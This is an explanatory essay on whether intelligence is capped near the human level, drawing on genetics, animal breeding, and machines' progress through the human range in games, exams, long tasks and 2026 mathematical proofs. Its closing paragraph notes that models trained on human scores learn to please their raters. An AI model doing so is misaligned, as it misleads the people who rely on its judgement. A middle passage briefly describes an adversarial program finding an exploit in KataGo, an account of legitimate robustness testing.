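Most of the large genetic studies look at years of schooling, which is easier to record than intelligence. According to *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*, the first large one, in 2013, covered about 125,000 people and found three variants, each explaining about 0.02% of the differences between people. Later studies covered up to three million people and found thousands of variants. The latest genetic score explains up to 17% of the differences in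 schooling, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Jeanne Savage and colleagues (2018) studied intelligence itself in about 270,000 people and could explain up to 5% of the differences.

These scores reflect people's surroundings as well as the direct effects of their genes. Parents who pass on genes that helped them stay at school may also fill the house with books. Some variants happen to be more common in places with better schools. The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* describes a simulation in which two populations have no genetic difference in a trait, only different surroundings, yet the resulting score shows a vast genetic gap between them.

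Comparing siblings removes most of this problem. Siblings share parents and usually a home, and they inherit one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so a link between their scores and their schooling is much more likely to be causal. According to gcbias (2022), a population genetics website, direct effects account for as little as a quarter to a third of the variance that a schooling score explains. That would cut the 17% to about 5%. Laurence Howe and colleagues (2022) studied 178,086 siblings and found that comparing them reduced the estimated effects of genetic variants by nearly half for schooling but only by roughly a fifth for cognitive ability. The two results for schooling agree, since halving every effect leaves a quarter of the explained variance.

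Weak prediction doesn't refute Hsu, because his argument depends on the variants existing, whether or not anyone has found them. It does affect the estimate of how much room there is. Twin studies suggest that more than half of the variation in adult intelligence is genetic, and researchers still argue about why the scores capture so much less. The table's last column is close to the most pessimistic case, where there is nothing left to find. Even in that column, bad versions with a frequency of 10% leave room for 11 standard deviations, if their effects simply add up.

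Weak prediction more immediately limits what parents could gain by choosing among embryos. Hsu expected that parents who could choose among ten or so might raise a child's IQ by 15 points or more. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) calculated that the average gain would be about 2.5 points with the genetic scores then available.

### Whether the effects keep adding up

Hsu has evidence that the effects of genetic variants add up among living people. He lists IQ correlations of 0.77 for identical twins raised apart and 0.38 for ordinary siblings raised apart. Siblings share about half as much of the DNA that varies between people as identical twins do, and their IQs are about half as strongly correlated. If ability depended mainly on particular combinations of variants, siblings would be much less alike than that, because inheritance breaks combinations up. The samples are small, at 87 and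 144 pairs. Aysu Okbay and colleagues (2022) ran a better test in a study of three million people. They looked for variants for which two copies had more or less than twice the effect of one, and found none that mattered for schooling.

But a short piece of a curve can look straight. Suppose the harm from mutational load rises with the square of the number of faults. Going from 1,000 faults to 900 would then give 95% of the gain that a straight line would predict, and researchers could easily miss the shortfall. Removing all 1,000 would give only half the predicted gain.

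Height shows that the linear relationship must break down at some point. Loïc Yengo and colleagues (2022) found 12,111 variants that affect height in a study of 5.4 million people. Hsu's calculation would then put the tallest possible genome 156 genetic standard deviations above the average. At about 6 centimetres per standard deviation, the tallest possible man would be more than 11 metres tall, and the shortest would have a height of about minus 8 metres. Even if unequal frequencies and effects reduced the distance from the average by four fifths, the shortest man's height would still be negative.

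The second doubt is about side effects, because most variants affect more than one trait. For intelligence, the known side effects are mostly good. Savage and colleagues found that variants linked to higher test scores tend to go with a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, though with a higher risk of autism. This fits the idea that many of the bad versions are simply faults. But these findings apply within the present range of intelligence, and a guppy experiment gives a reason for caution. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for larger brains. After two generations, the large-brained females did better on a test of number, but the large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer young. A similar trade-off may have kept human brains at their present size.

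### What happens when breeders keep going

Breeders have pushed many traits well outside their original range. The longest experiment began in 1896 at the University of Illinois, where researchers bred each year from the maize plants with the most or least oil or protein in their kernels. The first ears had roughly 4% to 6% oil, and after 100 generations the high-oil line had about 20%. Hsu quotes the geneticist James Crow, who wrote that the high and low lines were about 32 of the original standard deviations apart, with no sign that the variation was running out.

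Selection for low oil did end after almost 90 generations, by which time hardly any oil was left to remove and the seeds germinated poorly. Hens have met a different limit. By Hsu's account, wild hens laid about one egg a month and farm hens now lay nearly one a day, which is probably more than any wild hen ever managed. But a hen's body takes about 25 hours to make an egg, so breeders can't raise the laying rate much further without changing how the egg is made. B. H. Yoo bred fruit flies for extra bristles and described them in 1980. Some of the genetic variants that raised the bristle count killed any fly that inherited two copies.

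Oil content is a much simpler trait than intelligence, which depends on many parts of the brain working together. Running speed may be a closer match, and breeding for it has had less impressive results. Mark Denny (2008) found that winning speeds in the three most famous American thoroughbred races levelled off between about 1949 and 1973, despite continued breeding for speed. Patrick Sharman and Alastair Wilson (2015) found that British racehorses were still getting faster, especially over short distances, so the American plateau may not be a true limit.

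The closest thing to a selection experiment on intelligence was done with rats. From the 1920s, Robert Tryon bred one line from the rats that made the fewest errors in a maze and another from those that made the most. After seven generations the two lines hardly overlapped, and further selection did little to separate them. Lloyd Searle (1949) then tested them on other tasks and found that the "bright" rats were not generally better learners. They seemed to be more strongly driven by food, among other differences. Tryon had selected for success in one maze, which depended partly on traits other than intelligence.

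### Ten thousand years of selection

The most direct evidence about humans is open to a similar doubt. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. Migration changes the frequency of almost every variant, so they first estimated how likely each person was to carry a variant, given that person's relatedness to everyone else in the sample. They then tested whether knowing when the person lived improved the prediction. A variant whose frequency changes in the same direction in many separate places and periods has probably been under selection.

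The score that predicts performance on intelligence tests today rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, mostly before 2,000 years ago. That sounds like a large rise in intelligence, but it is a rise in the score. If the score explains 5% of the differences between people, 0.74 standard deviations of it corresponds to

$$0.74 \times \sqrt{0.05} \times 15 \approx 2.5 \text{ IQ points}$$

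or more if variants missing from the score moved in the same direction.

Akbari and colleagues tried to rule out leftover effects of migration. They repeated the schooling analysis with variant effects measured in East Asia, where any leftover pattern should be unrelated to European history. The trend was still clear. It was weaker and only just significant when they used effects measured within families. They found no trend for brain volume.

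In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks, who argued for recent rapid evolution long before this study, calls the work on scores its most controversial part. Scores rely on variants that are inherited alongside the ones that affect a trait, and those associations may have been different in ancient populations. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer asks what selection was acting on when schooling didn't exist, in *Richard Hanania on Race and Intelligence* (2026), a reply to a writer who had used the study to support claims about race. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* gives the study partial support. It also reports a rise in a cognitive score among 3,244 ancient people, but no change in the part of the score that comes from fast-evolving DNA linked to language.

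David Reich, whose laboratory produced the study, shares some of Turkheimer's uncertainty. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, he said that the schooling score also correlates with obesity, walking pace and the age at which women have their first child. He suggested, while admitting to some hand-waving, that the underlying trait might be a tendency to delay gratification. That tendency leads people to have fewer children, but only in some conditions are those children better provided for. In Iceland the schooling score fell by about 0.1 standard deviations during the last century, roughly 16 times as fast as it had risen in the ancient data.

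If Reich is even partly right, selection never pushed steadily towards the highest possible intelligence. The average rose when the variants behind it helped people leave descendants, and stopped rising or fell when they didn't. So the pause 2,000 years ago is poor evidence of a biological limit, especially since people still differ in the same variants. The earlier rise also counts against Miles's view that culture had already left selection nothing to act on, but only if the score tracks intelligence.

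### Why the record is unlikely to be the limit

If only one billion people had ever lived instead of 100 billion, the record for intelligence would probably be about 6.0 standard deviations above the average instead of 6.7. Because the record depends on how many people have lived, it would be a coincidence if the present one were also the limit of what brains can do.

In the even-frequency version of Hsu's calculation, the record-holder would have about 10,470 good copies out of 20,000, or 52%. Someone ten standard deviations above the average would need only about 240 more. It would be surprising if the first 470 copies above the average all helped and the next 240 did nothing, especially since breeders have often produced plants and animals that surpass the best of the original stock. Genetics therefore counts against a cap at the level of the ablest people so far, even for brains of the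 current human design.

Genetics can't show how far above the ablest people the limit lies. The gains from having fewer genetic faults may already be shrinking among these people, and IQ scores wouldn't reveal it, because scorers fit them to a bell curve. Or removing each fault may help equally until the gains stop. Suppose people carry 1,000 faults on average, and a brain with fewer than 700 works no better than one with exactly 700. The limit would then be about nine standard deviations above average, instead of about 30 if the gains continued down to zero faults. Even the ablest person yet born would have had nearly 800 faults, so every study of living people would come out the same in either case.

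## What happened when machines passed through the human range

Studies of machines can look beyond the ablest living person, because engineers have built programs that started below the weakest human player of a game and ended above the strongest. Their progress tests two predictions. If Yudkowsky is right that all people are close together in intelligence, a program that reaches the bottom of the human range should pass the top soon afterwards. If the ceiling claim is right, progress should stop or slow sharply near the level of the ablest people.

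The first prediction is hard to test cleanly, because

$$\text{crossing time} = \frac{\text{width of the human range}}{\text{speed of progress}}$$

If programs took 50 years to cross the human range, the range could be wide or progress could have been slow. Knowing how long they spent below the range and how fast they improved above it helps to tell which.

### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts worked out how long machines took to go from beginner to superhuman level at five tasks. A beginner knows the rules but has hardly played, and a superhuman program beats the best living player.

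| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 33 |
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 50 |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner | High professional level | About 20 |
| ImageNet, a test of naming objects in photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

Chess programs spent almost no time below the human range. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos, playing on a small board without bishops, beat a woman who had learnt the game a week earlier. IBM's Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by 2006 a program on an ordinary computer could beat his successor, Vladimir Kramnik. Measured in years of chess programming, the weakest and strongest human players are therefore half a century apart, whereas they sit side by side on Yudkowsky's line.

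ImageNet is only an apparent exception, because the people at the two ends of its human range differed in something much smaller than chess skill. Olga Russakovsky and colleagues (2015) reported that a person who had practised on the test got 5.1% of the pictures wrong, and another who had practised less got 12% wrong. Both people could see perfectly well, and a good part of the difference came from how well they knew the test's 1,000 categories, which include 120 breeds of dog.

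### Why it took so long

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander used to find Yudkowsky's argument convincing, and Go was his favourite example. In 1997 the best Go program needed a large handicap to beat an 11-year-old. By September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, but six months later DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Then Alexander saw Grace's histories of computer chess and Go, which showed that the programs had improved gradually for decades. He went through the possible explanations in the 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*.

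The first was Grace's point that mutational load would create a spread in human intelligence even if brains were hard to improve. Alexander thought this left too much unexplained, because he still expected the gap between a mouse and an average person to be immeasurably larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. The explanation also implies no particular time for a program to cross the human range, so crossing times can hardly count against it.

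Another possibility is that brains are built for other things and play chess only by a kind of emulation. Alexander imagines a child with a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages only a few operations a second however fast the computer is. A bad chess player might be using the brain just as inefficiently, while a good one has found a way to use more of its power. The human range would then be wide at chess, even if people differ little at the things brains evolved to do.

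Driving is a fair test because it depends on seeing objects and moving among them. Alexander thought it counted against the idea, since self-driving cars in 2017 seemed to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best. They have since improved. In 2004, the best entrant in a desert race for driverless cars covered about seven miles of a roughly 150-mile course. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported roughly four fifths fewer injury crashes than human drivers have in the same areas. That progress took about two decades, much the same as in StarCraft, so emulation can't be the main reason that crossings are slow.

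Alexander's third idea was that a machine is far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, and averages out in between. Self-driving cars had excellent reflexes but were bad at driving on ice. For years after Deep Blue's win, people could still find positions that confused chess programs, and a person working with a program could beat either alone. This unevenness could make a machine slow to pass people at a whole task even if it passes them quickly at each part. Suppose a task needs five skills, and a program takes two years to cross the human range in each, starting in years 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. It will take 22 years to get above the human range in all five.

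A program's skills can remain uneven even after it surpasses humans. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. It found a way of surrounding stones that KataGo misjudged, and an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learnt the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a similar program. So there is good evidence that skills are uneven, but Alexander still found it surprising that their average fell within the human range so often.

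Alexander's last suggestion was that the human range really is enormous. He imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On this scale the village idiot is far above the chimpanzee, but a program that improves steadily would spend most of its time within the human range. Alexander's evidence was brain size. In a sample of 46 men, brain volumes ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have between 275 and 500. The gap between the largest and smallest men's brains is therefore 450 cubic centimetres, compared with 550 between the smallest man's and the largest chimpanzee's. This is weak support, as he admits, and brain volume correlates only loosely with intelligence among people.

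He drew two opposite conclusions from a wide human range. AI might cross it slowly in science and politics, as it had in chess. But if evolution produced such a wide range so quickly, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to make bigger. When he wrote, he saw no sign that AI had become easy to improve in this way.

### The price of looking ahead

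One of Alexander's readers had a simpler explanation for chess, that the programs used a very inefficient method. They looked at the possible moves, the replies, the replies to those, and so on. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking $d$ half-moves ahead means examining about $35^d$ positions. A standard shortcut, which skips lines that can't affect the choice, reduces this to about $35^{d/2}$, or roughly $6^d$.

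If computers double in speed every two years, they become $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) times as fast in 50 years. Looking one half-move further takes a chess program six times as much work, so this speedup lets it see about 10 half-moves further. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson found that each additional half-move raised his program Belle's rating by around 200 points at the depths he tested. At that rate, 10 half-moves would add about 2,000 points, which is the gap between a beginner and the world champion.

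The calculation is crude, since programmers also improved their methods and each extra half-move of search adds less playing strength, but it shows that the 50-year crossing need not reflect any large difference between human brains. A champion notices which positions matter, rather than looking at 34 million times as many as a beginner. The crossing was slow partly because the computing needed for each step grew exponentially.

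### The tasks nobody remembers

Another reader, alexsloat, answered Alexander's question about why machines so often fall within the human range by arguing that people hold contests against computers only where both sides have a chance. Nobody organises a match between a person and a computer at compiling spreadsheets or charming voters.

This bias can be very strong. Suppose programs cross the human range in one year for half of all tasks and in 50 years for the other half, with the crossings beginning at random dates. At any moment, the slow crossings in progress will outnumber the fast ones by 50 to 1. Arithmetic was a fast crossing. ENIAC, finished in 1945, did 5,000 additions a second, and it never went through a period of being about as good as a bank clerk.

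AI Impacts' list contains games with decades of records, which are the tasks where machines are most likely to have taken decades to cross the human range. The list refutes the claim that machines always cross that range quickly. It doesn't give a typical crossing time, because quick crossings leave few records to collect.

### Exams with human tiers

Since 2022 language models have been moving through the human range on a great many tests at once. Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, combines the results into a single figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each test $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $a_b$. The expected score is

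$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. With a steepness of 1, a model one unit above that difficulty should score 73%. Researchers can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab put people on a scale of this kind by sorting their scores on the same tests into tiers and treating each tier as if it were a model.

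| Tier | Capability | When the best models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Just above GPT-5, at 2.81 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

The domain expert is 1.99 units above the average human, and the top performer is 1.99 units above the domain expert. Models went from average to expert in about two and a half years. If the forecast holds, they will have gone from average to top in five years, a tenth of the time it took in chess.

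Years are a poor unit for this comparison, though, because AI companies have increased computing power much faster than chip makers alone could. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing used to train the largest models grows four- or fivefold a year. Over five years, that is a 1,000- to 3,000-fold increase, compared with a 34-million-fold increase for chess. So even measured by computing power, the recent crossing of the human range seems to have taken a smaller increase, which is closer to Alexander's hydrogen bomb example than to anything he could see in 2017.

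The human data in this comparison are very limited, with only two to four scores for most tiers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the skilled generalist is one doctoral student in computer science, who got 40%, and the top performer is one former olympiad medallist, who got 90%. On GPQA, a science test with four choices per question, the skilled generalists scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The 35% figure for mathematicians on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems than MATH, counts every problem that at least one of several teams solved in four and a half hours.

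The Lab also had to leave out eight of the 38 tests, mainly ones on common sense, because including them ranked the average human above domain experts. Ordinary people had mostly taken tests that are easy for people and hard for machines, while experts had taken hard science exams. A single scale can't account for experts' ability to pass the easy tests too.

A later version of the scale, from the summer of 2026, has four axes in place of one. To get a stable answer from such patchy data, with only 6% of the possible scores filled in, its makers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis. Even so, four of the ten runs of the model placed the human tiers differently. In the other six, the machines were in a different position on each axis:

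- In scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models were above every human tier. On one multiple-choice chemistry test, experts scored 43% and the best model 81%.
- In long practical tasks on a computer, they were about level with skilled generalists.
- In abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average people but were still below experts.
- In older question-answering tests, people were ahead, but only because nobody had run those tests on recent models.

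On the science axis, every model since 2023 was already above the human tiers, so models crossed the human range quickly. The makers note that these tests mostly reward remembering facts from a whole field. No person has read as widely as a language model, and the human range is narrow compared with what a machine can store, as it is for digit span. Models are progressing more slowly on the puzzle axis, where they are forecast to reach the top human tier in mid-2028. Alexander's idea of uneven skills would predict this difference between the axes, which a single average hides.

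The recent record is also biased, but toward fast progress, unlike the earlier record, which was full of board games on which machines improved slowly. Test makers aim for questions slightly too hard for current models, and the companies then work to solve those same questions. As a result, many recent tests are ones on which models quickly went from very poor to excellent.

### Tasks measured in hours of human work

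METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a unit with more meaning outside exams. For METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on software and reasoning tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. If a task takes a person $t$ hours and the model's horizon is $h$, the fitted chance of success is

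$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With $\beta = 1$, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed half the time on 27-hour tasks, 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours and 90% of the time on three-hour tasks. The horizon says nothing about how long the model itself takes, which is usually much less.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

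This unit lets us directly estimate how widely skilled people vary. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-ran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. An error as large as the typical spread between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models improve by that factor in a little over four months, so they go from the level of a typical slow professional to that of a typical fast one in less than nine.

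That strongly supports Yudkowsky's prediction, but the evidence covers only people who had the right training and finished the task. METR averages the times of successful attempts, and when ErnestScribbler also counted the failures, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Most adults could not do any of the longer tasks in any amount of time, so a scale in hours cannot represent them. The trend is much more robust than the individual horizons, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

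When a task takes humans ten times as long, the added difficulty for a machine varies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared human times with the difficulty of 228 tasks for 26 AI systems. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the machines. Going from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Estimates of long horizons are uncertain because there are few long tasks and some of their human times are guesses. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of a model whose horizon was estimated early in the year at 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

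The largest doubt is whether any of this carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own employees' use of AI. One projection was that in September 2026 AI would complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That length is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. The gap partly reflects differences between the tasks. A request from a colleague is often vague, depends on things nobody wrote down, and may be impossible, so a newly hired expert would also fail at some of them. To place the machines within the human range, we would need that expert's success rate on the same requests.

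In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of the capability index. The index's "domain expert" label clearly describes exam results, and a model can outscore experts on an exam but still do worse than them at work.

METR found a similar weakness in judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the best recent models were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models seem to be inside the human range at this task and improving.

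### Whether progress slowed at the top

Chess has the longest record of machines performing above the human range. Programs took 50 years to go from a beginner's rating of about 800 to a champion's 2,800, an average gain of 40 points a year. They kept improving after that, and the strongest are now rated around 3,600. The additional 800 points average 40 a year if the superhuman period began 20 years ago, in 2006, or about 28 a year if it began with Deep Blue in 1997.

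The ratings above 3,000 come almost entirely from programs playing one another, so they connect to human ratings only through older, weaker programs. There are also signs that programs are approaching a limit set by the game itself, far above any human's level. Most experts think chess is a draw with perfect play, and top programs already draw most of their games from the normal starting position. Organisers of computer tournaments now make them begin from lopsided openings to get decisive results.

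Go programs improved faster after they surpassed human players. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

In draughts, the best human may have been close to the best possible play. Marion Tinsley lost only seven games in a 45-year career, two of them to the program Chinook. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues, who had built Chinook, proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. No player can improve on a draw against a perfect opponent, so progress ended not far above the top of the human range. This is not true of chess and Go, which have vastly more positions than the roughly $5 \times 10^{20}$ in draughts.

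Progress in language models does not appear to have slowed after they passed the expert tier in 2025. On the published version of the capability index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) puts GPT-6 Astra at 166, so the best models have kept improving. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's detailed study of progress at Anthropic, which found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A ceiling near the human level should have slowed progress.

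### Problems that people had not solved

Exams can't measure far above the human range, because people who know the answers set the questions, but open problems in mathematics don't have this limit. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) describes how, on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s.

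The conjecture is about two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. Larger tables follow the same pattern with more terms. For a table with 20 rows, the determinant and the permanent each have $20!$ terms, about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. The minus signs make cancellations possible, so a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the best known method took about $2^n$ steps for $n$ rows.

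Valiant conjectured that no real shortcut exists, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than $n^2$, $n^3$ or any other fixed power of $n$. Anthropic's proof shows that it must grow at least as fast as

$$e^{c(\ln n)^{4/3}}$$

for some constant $c$. A fixed power $n^k$ is the same as $e^{k \ln n}$, so the expression above is larger once $c(\ln n)^{1/3}$ exceeds $k$. With $c = 1$, it overtakes $n^2$ at about 3,000 rows. OpenAI's proof has the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3, which gives a weaker bound but still beats every fixed power. Both companies supplied versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

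Three days earlier, Aaronson (2026) had reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann made the original conjecture, about the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859. The Lean version of the proof is 17.4 million lines long.

The most useful result for the ceiling claim is about multiplying tables of numbers, because it establishes where the ceiling is. The school method takes about $n^3$ steps to multiply two $n \times n$ tables. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 people had lowered it to 2.3713. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI's system reached 9/4, or 2.25, in October 2026 and proved in November that no lower exponent is possible.

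People had therefore lowered the exponent by 0.63 of the possible 0.75, or 84%, before machines did the rest. By that measure, human mathematicians were not far from the limit at finding fast methods, but they had made no progress in proving that no faster method exists. Any method has to write out $n^2$ answers, so the exponent can't be below 2, but nobody had proved that it was higher. Aaronson had not expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

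People had come even closer to the ceiling in finding minimum spanning trees, which connect a set of points using the smallest total length of links. Their best method that didn't rely on chance took time proportional to the size of the problem multiplied by a factor that never exceeds about 4 in practice. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method without that factor, and wrote that AI had generated the main ideas. No method can be fundamentally faster, because every method has to read the input. How far people are from a ceiling evidently varies a great deal, even within one subject.

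These results refute the ceiling claim for proving theorems, because very able people had worked on the problems for decades and had every reason to solve them. The results are weaker evidence of a second threshold above the human one. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP end with diagonalisation, a nineteenth-century technique, and Deutsch could say that people would have found the proofs with more time. People also posed all of these problems and decided that they mattered.

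It is less clear whether people can follow the proofs. OpenAI released 372 results on a single day in October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day that apparently almost none of them had yet been understood by anyone. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards that conjecture for many years. She called part of the proof "some alien craziness" and could not read the paper without AI help. But she got a usable statement of one step by asking a model to collect it from all over the paper, and she suspected that a more natural proof exists. That sounds more like a very badly written proof than one beyond human understanding, as prime numbers are beyond Chomsky's rat, but one person's first evening with the proof can't settle the question.

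### Learning from human work

Before these results, many people argued that language models could not surpass humans because their basic training is to predict the next word of text that people wrote. A model that predicted perfectly would write exactly as people do, mistakes included. On this view, a model might at best imitate Einstein, and would have no way to learn what no author knew.

Yudkowsky replied in 2023 that predicting a text can require more ability than writing it. When Frank Cole wrote the two factors of $2^{67} - 1$ on a blackboard, he already knew them. A model that had to predict the digits before they appeared would have to find the factors itself. The example shows that the training task has no ceiling at the human level, but not that a model trained on it will exceed that level, since a real model would mostly learn to write plausible digits.

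In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested the argument on chess in *Transcendence*. They trained models only on records of games between weak players, with one model limited to players rated up to 1,000 and another to players rated up to 1,300. Both learnt to play at about 1,500. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,500 should score about 95% against one rated 1,000.

The improvement came from how the models chose their moves. A model gives each move $i$ a probability $p_i$, and a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, changes these to

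$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the best move, and the rest split evenly among six bad ones. At a temperature of 1, the model copies the players and picks the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it picks that move 73% of the time, and close to 0 it almost always does. Lowering the temperature in effect takes a vote among the players, so their separate mistakes cancel out.

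Voting can't correct a mistake that most players share. If 60% of them fall for the same trap, the model at low temperature will make that mistake every time. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not get above 1,500, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to less varied games. Their experiment therefore refuted the strict argument that a student can't surpass its teachers, but left open the weaker one that it can't surpass them by much.

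AlphaGo Zero had already shown how to get around the looser form. It learnt Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself and reinforcing whatever led to wins. Companies now train language models in a similar way on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. A model can try thousands of approaches, including ones that no person has written down, and learn from those that work. The model starts from human writing, but the checker accepts any correct solution, whether or not a person could have found it.

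If this explanation is right, progress should be fastest where answers are easy to check, and mostly it is. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and notes that other kinds of task may not have had one. The weak results on designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments fit the same pattern. Usually only human opinion is available to score those tasks, so a model trained on the scores learns to please the people who give them, and the old argument still partly holds. Some judgements, such as forecasts and choices of research direction, can eventually be checked against what happens, but a model that learns from such results has to wait for them, as people do.
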